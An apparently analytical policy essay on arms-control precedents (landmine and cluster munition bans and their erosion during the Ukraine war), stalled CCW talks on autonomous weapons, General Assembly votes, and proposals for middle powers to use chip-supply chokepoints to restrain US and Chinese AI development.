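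A company may also stop because it has run out of customers. Textron was the last American maker of cluster munitions. The Pentagon had not ordered any since 2007, so the company depended on foreign buyers. In 2016 the US government held up a delivery to Saudi Arabia, which was using the weapons in Yemen. Textron stopped production that year and told shareholders that the political climate had made export approvals hard to get. Stigma helped create that climate, although evidence of civilian deaths in Yemen might have been enough to create it without a treaty.

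The last route is through allies. A country that has banned a weapon may not want an ally to store it there. The United States removed its antipersonnel mines from Norway in 2002 and had removed its cluster munitions from both Norway and Britain by 2010. The removals made the weapons less convenient to use in a European war, but the United States did not have to destroy them. The Oslo convention also lets parties fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions, as long as they do not use the weapons themselves or ask for their use. Without this exception, fewer NATO members would have signed.

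The weakness of these routes is that they all work through listed companies, free newspapers and allies whose cooperation a government needs. The United States has all of these in abundance, but China's arms makers belong to the state, its press does not campaign against its army, and it has few allies with bases to close. These methods may have had some influence on China, since nobody has found it making landmines, but Handicap International reports signs of new Chinese production of cluster munitions. If third-party states used the same methods on military AI, they would probably restrain the United States more than China. American officials who already expect Beijing to cheat would see that as a reason to resist.

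### What the war in Ukraine did to the treaties

Much of the evidence since Russia began its full-scale war in February 2022 counts against both norms. Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively and cluster munitions repeatedly. It had signed neither treaty, so it broke no promise, but international opinion did not deter it. Landmine Monitor (2024) records that in 2023 Russia became the first country to vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the mine ban.

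Ukraine did break a promise it made by joining the Ottawa convention. Landmine Monitor found growing signs in 2024 and 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using antipersonnel mines, though the scale was unclear. In July 2025 Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations for the rest of the war. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls both the use and the suspension unlawful. According to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), speakers at the launch of the 2025 survey said the treaty forbids use "under any circumstances" and allows no exemptions. A withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends, so Ukraine cannot leave now either. Ukraine also uses cluster munitions, but it never joined the Oslo convention, which bans them.

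The United States then supplied both weapons to Ukraine. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports at least seven American transfers of cluster munitions between July 2023 and October 2024. Britain, Canada and Spain, all close allies and parties to the convention, publicly disagreed with the first transfer, but it went ahead because Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. The United States also transferred antipersonnel mines twice, in November and December 2024, after exporting none for more than 30 years.

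American policy has moved further from the norm since then. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, partly replacing the supply that ended with Textron. In December the United States voted against the UN resolution on cluster munitions for the first time, and only Russia voted with it. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private companies, one of them Bulgarian. Bulgaria is a party to the convention, so the influence allies are supposed to have on the United States may fail when both want the same side to win.

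The withdrawals damage the precedent most, because the countries leaving had accepted the norm. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Oslo convention. No country had left the Ottawa convention before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawals from it on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The treaty requires six months' notice, and Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025) gives the effective dates as 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

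These countries intend to produce mines. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to make a million from 2028. Finland destroyed about a million when it joined the treaty. Poland's order alone would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that parties to the treaty have destroyed since 1999.

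Supporters of the treaty can fairly reply that 162 countries remain. Norway, which borders Russia, has stayed in. Lebanon joined in 2026 during an armed conflict, although it might have been expected to value mines more than most countries. Raymond Johansen, who leads Norwegian People's Aid, argues that antipersonnel mines have very little use in modern warfare. The governments that left evidently disagree, and they had seen Russian minefields help stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has never banned, so it is hard to say how much the antipersonnel mines contributed.

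The five governments gave Russia as their reason for leaving the treaty, which matters for the wider question about military AI. All of them had belonged for more than a decade while the United States and China stayed out, and they left when the threat from Russia grew. A US–China agreement on landmines would not have kept Poland in.

A simple rule fits both the spread of the treaties and the retreat from them. Let v be the military value that a government sees in a weapon, and n the share of other states that have given it up. Let s be the price of being the only country that has not, in reputation, lost business and trouble with allies. The government gives up the weapon if

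s × n > v

Suppose, using invented numbers, that s is 0.5 and v is 0.3. The government will join once more than 60% of other states have, so a group of willing states can draw in more hesitant ones. If a nearby invasion then raises v to 0.6, the government will leave even if every other country stays, because s × n can never be more than 0.5. Poland behaved like this government. A government that cares little about foreign opinion has an s close to zero and will not join however many others sign, which is how Russia behaved.

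### How far landmines resemble military AI

A landmine factory makes nothing that civilians want, so a country can close it and lose only the mines. AI, by contrast, is one of the technologies that Project Ploughshares calls "omni-use" because they have so many military, civilian and commercial applications. No government will ban image recognition, so a treaty would have to forbid a particular use of it, such as picking out people to attack, and leave the underlying software alone. Countries could still destroy drones built for that purpose, but they could not permanently destroy the software, because anyone can keep a copy.

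The harm from autonomous weapons is also harder to identify. A doctor in Cambodia could tell that a mine had taken a patient's leg, and fragments often showed which country had made it. Someone hit by a missile has the same injuries whether a person or a program chose the target. Kamnerdrat thinks this explains much of the slow progress since 2013, when campaigners began to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Opponents of a ban could dismiss the threat as futuristic, whereas the harm from landmines was already visible. That objection has weakened since drones became widespread in the war in Ukraine, but it is still hard to prove what the software did. After the attack on the school in Minab, it took an investigation to connect the missile to old data in Maven.

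Governments have usually banned weapons only after seeing what they do. The main exception Project Ploughshares gives is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had used such lasers in war. Negotiators agreed on the protocol by consensus within the CCW, and both superpowers later joined it. The consensus rule therefore does not always prevent a ban, but this ban was narrow and covered a weapon that few armies thought they needed.

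The biggest difference is in military value. Retired generals said publicly that they could fight without antipersonnel mines. It would be hard to find 15 who would say the same of AI, given how much the Pentagon now wants to spend on it. In the rule above, v may be higher than s for many governments, in which case more signatories would make no difference to them.

However, neither the military value of a weapon nor the penalty for refusing to give it up is fixed. Project Ploughshares argues that negotiations can themselves lower the value that armies place on a weapon, as happened with landmines, which armies once considered indispensable. The penalty for refusal may also be higher for AI in one respect. Textron's customers were a handful of defence ministries, but the companies that make frontier models sell to the public all over the world and have more to lose from a damaged reputation.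 They also depend on a few foreign chip suppliers, which gives other countries leverage that the landmine campaign never had.

The political coalition against autonomous weapons is weaker than the one against landmines. Kamnerdrat notes that the Ottawa process succeeded in part because France and Britain broke with the United States, while the campaign on autonomous weapons has not yet won over any permanent member of the Security Council or any major military developer. The campaign is also divided over which arguments to make. Its leaders wanted to concentrate on protecting civilians, as the landmine campaign had, and pressed the academics in the coalition to drop arguments about arms races and global security because these stirred less emotion.

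Those arguments are hard to do without if the aim is to slow competition, because countries never raced each other to build landmines. An army lays mines to stop infantry and vehicles, and its need for them doesn't depend on whether its enemy has mines too. Canada could therefore destroy its stocks without becoming more vulnerable to the millions of mines Russia kept. The value of autonomous drones, however, depends on what the other side has. Drones hunt other drones, and software that reacts in milliseconds gives an enemy a reason to take people out of its own decisions. Unlike with landmines, a country that gave up such weapons alone would raise their value to its rival. The 162 signatures on the mine ban are therefore poor evidence of what as many signatures could do about drones.

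## Writing rules for autonomous weapons without great-power consent

Talks on autonomous weapons are a better test of what states can achieve without the great powers than talks on landmines were. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. A large majority now say they want binding rules, and in November 2026 they tried to start negotiating them.

### How one state can stop the rest

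The talks take place under the CCW, which governments adopted in 1980 as a framework. Nearly all of its restrictions are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers or the explosives that a war leaves behind. The newest protocol dates from 2003. A treaty on autonomous weapons would become the sixth, as Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

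Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can block a finished treaty, a meeting's agenda or even a single word. A larger majority doesn't help supporters while any party still objects. The toy model's minimum rule, in which the lowest score sets the result, describes this procedure almost exactly.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let the others adopt one and stay out. If it blocks them anyway, it may expect their rules to put it at a disadvantage, perhaps through the same stigma and pressure from allies that affected American policy on landmines. That would be modest evidence that rules written without the great powers can still affect them. But objecting takes little effort, so a veto doesn't prove that a government is worried about the rules.

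### What the draft would ban and regulate

The CCW's expert group has worked from a "rolling text", which its chair revises as the talks go on. The text's first tier would ban weapons that soldiers cannot use lawfully, because nobody can anticipate or control their effects. The second tier would allow other autonomous weapons but regulate their use. Armies might have to limit the types of target, for example, or the area and time in which a weapon can operate, and a person would remain responsible for the result. A drone that hunts armed men through a crowded city for a day would probably belong in the first tier, and a warship's missile defences in the second.

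Much of the first tier repeats existing law, which forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has asked for a broader ban that covers all autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants the same.

Russia contends that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. According to Jurist, most governments at the November conference disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. For example, the law requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but it does not specify how much of that judgement a commander can leave to a program that will choose the target hours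 later.

### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh had to decide what would follow the expert group's expiring mandate. In September 2026, the group had agreed on elements for a possible treaty, after the United States and Russia had deleted or weakened many widely supported provisions. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower version, with 30 days of talks over two years (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

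The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates in a video message for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By midweek Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in support. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates this support, since Jurist reports that the figure includes states that were merely open to an instrument. The 98 were still a clear majority, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

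The most detailed account of the next three days is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so some details rest on what delegates told him. The main changes to the text were these:

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
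|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

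The term "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, because the CCW is already a framework with protocols under it. The majority gave up the term during the night and then made larger concessions. They first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. By 2 am the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases had been removed by about 3:30 am.

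The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will wait until it has a draft to recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party will be able to veto either one.

The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. They have a point, since the new mandate is to produce an instrument, while the old one was only to formulate elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called the result a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

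Thöni's description of the next phase is more hopeful than the final mandate. He said the phase would clarify which weapons the laws of war should prohibit and which ones states could regulate instead, according to *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The mandate leaves out the phrase that would have committed states to do this. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", which seems a more accurate summary of what the majority wanted and did not get.

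### Who blocked the treaty

Russia and the United States played different parts, though most reports blame them together. Russia held up the agenda, and Løvold attributes the last objections, on Friday night, to Russia alone. The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The American role is less clear. The United States helped weaken the September text and argued for voluntary norms. In Løvold's account, it also gradually weakened the mandate alongside Russia. It may have been just as unwilling to accept the word "negotiate", but it did not need to say so while Russia was objecting.

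Løvold, Jurist and the Associated Press do not name China among the states that weakened the text. This is only weak evidence of Chinese support, since a government that expects another to use its veto can avoid using its own.

China's earlier statements are more informative. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, reviews them in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). China says it backs a binding instrument, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. It repeated this condition at the General Assembly in October 2025. Definitions are a large part of what negotiators would have to settle, so the condition could delay a treaty indefinitely.

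The ban that China has in mind is also very small. In a 2022 working paper it proposed to prohibit only weapons with all of five traits:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. It is fully autonomous, so that nobody can intervene while it operates.
3. Nobody can switch it off.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It can evolve in ways its makers do not control.

China would ban only weapons with all five traits, one of 32 possible combinations. Few generals would want such a weapon, and indiscriminate weapons are already illegal. A drone that picked out people to kill would be acceptable if it obeyed a recall signal, or if its software stayed fixed after it left the factory. For weapons outside the ban, China asks for "appropriate" human involvement, which Mako takes to mean that a person supervises the weapon and can stop it, but doesn't have to approve each target.

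In the same working paper, China (2022) asked the expert group to distinguish weapons that attack people from those that attack equipment, and offensive weapons from defensive ones. The first distinction could help negotiators, because a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would need it. But China proposed it to clarify the discussion and did not say it would give up either kind of weapon.

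Mako expects no real change from Beijing without outside pressure, and he does not think that pressure will come. His article predates the November conference, but nothing in the reports from Geneva contradicts it. China's position lets it advocate human control and keep its options open while others take the blame.

A US–China agreement therefore doesn't seem to be the bottleneck in the CCW. Even if the two governments had brought a joint text to Geneva, Russia could still have blocked it. Every state has a veto, so US and Chinese consent is necessary but not sufficient. The two could also consent without an agreement between them, since each would only have to not object.

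Still, a joint position might matter a great deal if other objectors would follow it. Suppose that seven parties might block a binding protocol. Four of them, the United States, Russia, Israel and Belarus, voted against the General Assembly's latest resolution on autonomous weapons, and the other three, China, India and Türkiye, have abstained on earlier ones. If each has a 70% chance of letting a protocol through, and they decide independently, the chance that all seven do so is

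0.7⁷ ≈ 8%

A US–China agreement that made those two decisions certain would raise the chance of success to 0.7⁵, or 17%. If the smaller states would instead follow the great powers, only three decisions count, and the agreement would raise the chance from 0.7³, or 34%, to 70%. These numbers are invented. The agreement roughly doubles the chance of success in both cases, but in the first case the protocol would still probably fail.

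### What the General Assembly votes show

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so its votes show what each government wants better than the CCW's results do. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
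| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Not against |

The five states that voted against on 29 October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Løvold's report does not name the nine that abstained. China was not among the opponents, and an abstention would fit its record.

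The request to states has become stronger since the first vote, while the size of the majority has barely changed. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) celebrated that first vote, on a resolution that stressed an urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly draft asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In 2026 states asked them to "advance to negotiations". Seven more states voted for this than for the milder 2025 text, even though the stronger wording could have put some governments off.

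The United States changed its vote the most, supporting the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and opposing those of 2025 and 2026. The change of president explains this better than anything in its relations with China. Joe Biden's officials also preferred voluntary rules to a treaty, so their votes did not commit the country to signing one. But those votes show that Washington can support multilateral talks on autonomous weapons while China abstains.

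Israel abstained in 2024 and then joined the United States in voting against the next two resolutions, which suggests that some smaller objectors follow a great power. Russia seems less sensitive to isolation. It kept its position after only Belarus and North Korea voted with it in 2024, although China's abstention may have made its isolation easier to accept.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine abstained in the General Assembly's final vote that year (Human Rights Watch, 2024). All five border Russia, and four of them have since left the landmine ban. Their caution probably has more to do with Russia than with US–China rivalry, and an agreement that left Russia out would do little to relieve it.

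A bilateral understanding with China may not lead the United States to support wider rules on the same subject. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States voted against it, a year after the Lima pledge with China on human control of nuclear weapons. But a new administration had taken office by then, and the resolution went further than the pledge.

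### REAIM after the United States stepped back

REAIM avoids the veto differently, because each government decides for itself whether to endorse a summit's text. About 60 did so in 2023 and again in 2024, but only 35 endorsed the "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States and China both sent smaller delegations there than to the 2024 summit in Seoul.

The earlier summits help separate the effect of China's absence from that of the United States. China endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 one, and the number of endorsements stayed about the same. The United States endorsed both, and when neither country endorsed the 2026 text, the number fell by more than 40%. The US decision may therefore influence other states much more than China's does, but three summits are little evidence, and delegates in Spain gave other reasons for not endorsing.

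In their Council on Foreign Relations analysis of the summit, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn see an opportunity in this for middle powers. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain built the REAIM process, so it can continue without the superpowers' permission. It could also take over some of the training and advice that the United States used to organise around its own political declaration on military AI.

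Their main argument is that diplomats and armed forces could lose touch with each other. UN talks are slow and concentrate on restrictions, while armed forces are already buying AI and want to know how to use it safely. Without contact between the two, diplomats may write rules for systems that no longer exist, and armed forces may adopt AI with haphazard policies or none. REAIM brings both groups together. A country with its first AI targeting system could learn there how others test theirs, which might help it avoid an accident.

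That is a good reason to keep REAIM going, but it has little to do with slowing competition. Horowitz and Kahn want measures that reduce risk "without constraining states from using this important technology". A summit that succeeded on those terms might speed up adoption, because armies buy more of what they trust. The fall from 60 endorsements to 35 is therefore a setback for common standards, but it is weaker evidence of whether states would accept limits on weapons.

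### Three ways to continue

States that want binding rules can stay in the CCW, take the subject to the General Assembly or hold a conference of their own.

| Route | Who can stop it | Likely position of the great powers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Any party | Inside, with vetoes | Two more years and no binding text |
| General Assembly | Enough states voting no | Free to attend, without vetoes | They boycott the talks or ignore the result |
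| Stand-alone conference | Nobody outside it | Mostly absent | A strong treaty for states with few of the weapons |

The case for the CCW is that the states with the most advanced weapons belong to it, so Washington, Moscow and Beijing will have accepted anything it adopts, as they did the protocol on blinding lasers. The 163 states also addressed their latest request to the CCW's parties, so many of them may not be ready to leave it. If they left before the end of 2028, Russia and the United States could say that the majority had abandoned a process it had just agreed to.

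Campaigners answer that they have heard this before. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots said that a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said afterwards that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Humanitarian groups want to move quickly because a weapon is harder to ban once it is common. Campaigners say that drones that choose their own targets have attacked in a few places, but that armies have not yet fielded them widely. But if armies do so by 2028, evidence of harm may start to accumulate, which the landmine campaign had and this one has lacked.

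The General Assembly offers a way around the veto that has worked before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed under Barack Obama, but the Senate never approved the treaty and Donald Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Russia has never signed.

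The precedent suggests a way to combine the first two routes. Negotiators could spend the next two years writing the best text they can in the CCW and, if one or two states then blocked it, put it to a vote in New York. The threat of a vote might itself make objectors more flexible. But the plan would work only if the text was still worth adopting, and in November the majority gave up most of what it wanted to keep Russia in the talks.

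The General Assembly can also produce a treaty that the great powers ignore. In 2017 a conference it had convened adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with 122 votes in favour, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. China may have joined the Arms Trade Treaty more because its obligations were light than because a large majority supported it.

A stand-alone conference would follow the model of the Ottawa and Oslo processes. It is hard to say how many states would attend. Løvold cites a count of 130 countries signalling support for a treaty, but only about 40 called for immediate negotiations at the expert group's session in September 2025. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how many would take part if it harmed their diplomatic relations, although more might join once talks began.

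Some sceptics think the argument about forums starts from a false choice. SIPRI (2025) found that governments weigh many factors in private but rarely mention them in the talks, where the only question seems to be whether to negotiate a treaty. SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard makes the same complaint in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. States could, for example, agree on testing guidelines while still arguing about a ban. That might bring in governments that will not sign a treaty but also do not want unreliable weapons.

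This is sensible advice for states that disagree in good faith. In Geneva, though, mixing binding and non-binding rules was how the protocol was dropped from the text. Governments that want to explore the middle ground can use this approach, but so can governments that want to avoid commitments. Under the consensus rule, the other states cannot proceed without them.

The seven states that proposed the October mandate could lead a separate process, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. They have experienced diplomats, come from four regions and have a text to start from. But none is a leading maker of military drones, so a treaty among only themselves would at first restrain very few autonomous weapons.

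## Using chips, trade and sanctions to press the superpowers

The countries that led the push for a treaty in Geneva have little to withhold from the superpowers. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have much more, because each dominates a stage in making advanced AI chips. These stages are chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers control them that they can cut others off. If these countries refused to supply any superpower that raced ahead, they might make racing unattractive to both the United States and China, which would then have less need for an agreement with each other.

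### Four suppliers that are hard to replace

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting light onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, as MIRI points out in a defence of its draft treaty. Demand for ASML's machines will probably exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

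The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. In June 2026, *中方手上真的有 EUV？* (TechNews, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suspected one had got there anyway. ASML strongly denied it. Chinese chipmakers use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need several passes to print comparable detail, and China is starting to build its own. According to *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), it will reportedly make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. In the same article, Paul Triolo cautions that a machine able to run around the clock for a year is much harder to build than one that merely works.

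A Chinese EUV machine is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but had not yet made working chips with it, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. ASML took about 13 years to get from its first prototypes in 2006 to machines that chipmakers used for mass production.

Taiwan's position rests on TSMC, which took 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and makes almost all leading AI chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that the company has become more open about its bargaining power, though so far it has used that power on customers, not governments. The United States is trying to reduce its dependence. TSMC announced a factory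 in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, so even the company that knows best how to build a plant needed about four and a half years.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate this market. In the second quarter, SK Hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). Samsung's share had been 21% one quarter earlier, so an established maker can quickly fill part of a gap in supply. But Micron would have to grow more than fivefold to supply the whole market, and it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

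Japan's strength is in chemicals. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern from a lithography machine. Three Japanese companies sell about 90% of the photoresist used in EUV machines, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. A rival can't simply copy the formula. Each new generation of chips requires hundreds of rounds of testing between the chemical company and the chipmaker, according to Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*.

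China wants to make 40% of its own photoresist by the end of 2026, up from about 10% in 2024, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. This photoresist would mostly be for older chips. One Chinese company's recent advance was a resist for 45-nanometre chips, a generation that dates from about 2007. Even so, *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026) describes growing Chinese investment in the advanced materials that Japanese firms have long dominated.

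There are few reliable estimates of how long it would take to replace each supplier. The estimates below are rough and based on how long comparable projects have taken.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Their share | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Five years or more |
| Making leading AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all | Four to six years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 83% | Two to four years |
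| EUV photoresist | TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu (Japan) | About 90% | Two to five years |

The table does not show how soon each refusal would take effect. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, TSMC would keep making chips with those it already has, although they would need spare parts and ASML's engineers. Photoresist would run out sooner because it spoils within months, which limits stockpiling. A Taiwanese refusal would affect American data centres almost at once. Pressure from the Netherlands, the hardest supplier to replace, would therefore take the longest to work. Taiwan could apply pressure fastest, but it depends on American protection and is the least likely to do so.

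Japan tried this kind of pressure on South Korea in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running, partly by buying EUV photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after the Korean government had spent heavily on domestic suppliers. An embargo on a superpower could fail in the same two ways, because suppliers have plants abroad and customers look for alternatives as soon as a supplier threatens them.

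### An agreement to penalise whoever races

Third-party states would have to act together to put real pressure on either superpower. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* concludes that middle powers acting alone are largely unable to make the superpowers stop. Countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years.

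The group behind that forecast then designed an agreement to make full use of those years. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the agreement to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. He thinks the plan is unworkable but praises it as perhaps the only public attempt to spell out what it would take for outsiders to stop the superpowers from developing superintelligence.

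Members would start by controlling exports of AI hardware and software and restricting imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. To escape these restrictions, a country would have to join and accept inspections of its AI development, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty. The agreement would not depend on help from either superpower at the start.

Penalties would then rise as a country's research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would set the red lines and the penalty for crossing each one in advance, so a superpower would know exactly what to expect. All members would impose the penalty together, which would make it hard for the superpower to single one out for retaliation.

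The closest precedent for the trade measures is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its parties to trade certain chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in exports if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in April 1997, days before the treaty took effect. The threat of exclusion helped to bring in a superpower, but its government had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. Nobody has used trade measures to make a superpower give up a technology that its government badly wanted.

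The agreement's last resort is force. Its members would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and would claim a right to defend themselves against it. The legal basis for this is weak. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would extend that to an attack about to happen, but a training run in a data centre is neither. The members could not create this right among themselves either, because a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it. In practice, they would be announcing that they might start a war, and the agreement's wording could not remove that risk.

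### Which countries would be enough

The agreement would enter into force once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without cutting off any trade, so the first to join would not have to confront a superpower alone. The threshold has to be low enough to reach without either superpower. The United States and China together have about 43% of the world's GDP and 21% of its population, so the coalition would need roughly a third of the rest of the world's GDP and a quarter of the rest of its population.

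The table below uses rounded International Monetary Fund and United Nations estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates. The "wealthy group" is the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Reaches both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | 7% | 3% | No |
| Wealthy group | 31% | 10% | No |
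| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Wealthy group and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| Wealthy group, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 35% | 22% | Yes |

No coalition of rich countries has enough people, and the most populous third-party states have too little GDP. The European Union and India could reach both figures most easily by joining together. But India wants military AI of its own and has pressed for narrow definitions in Geneva, so it would be hard to recruit. Without India, the rich countries would need the next four most populous third-party states, or a larger number of smaller ones.

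The thresholds are also a poor measure of leverage. The European Union and India could bring the agreement into force, but they would control only one of the four chokepoints, and TSMC could keep supplying the United States with chips. The four countries that hold the chokepoints could stop most production of AI chips, yet they fall far short of both thresholds. A large coalition without Taiwan would have to rely on its markets. If the European Union and India closed their markets to American AI companies, those companies would lose customers, which would matter to investors but would not stop a government-funded programme.

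Taiwan is the member whose refusal would have the quickest effect, but it would need a special arrangement, as in MIRI's draft treaty, because its legal status is disputed.

### Chips in exchange for access

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, would use the same chokepoints for a different purpose. It expects that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that other democracies will be left far behind. It therefore proposes that middle powers help the United States beat China in return for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

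If Washington refused, the middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is well outside what politicians now consider acceptable, but sees no other threat that would work. The middle powers would also host data centres and invest in AI companies, so that cutting these countries off would be expensive.

The United States might stop honouring the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed foreign chips. Forethought therefore suggests that allies demand "kill switches", meaning some way to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. They would also ask that superintelligence be built to refuse to help the United States attack or subjugate them. Such a refusal would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to show that no future American government could retrain, replace or overpower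 the system. Forethought compares that task to predicting the winner of a civil war.

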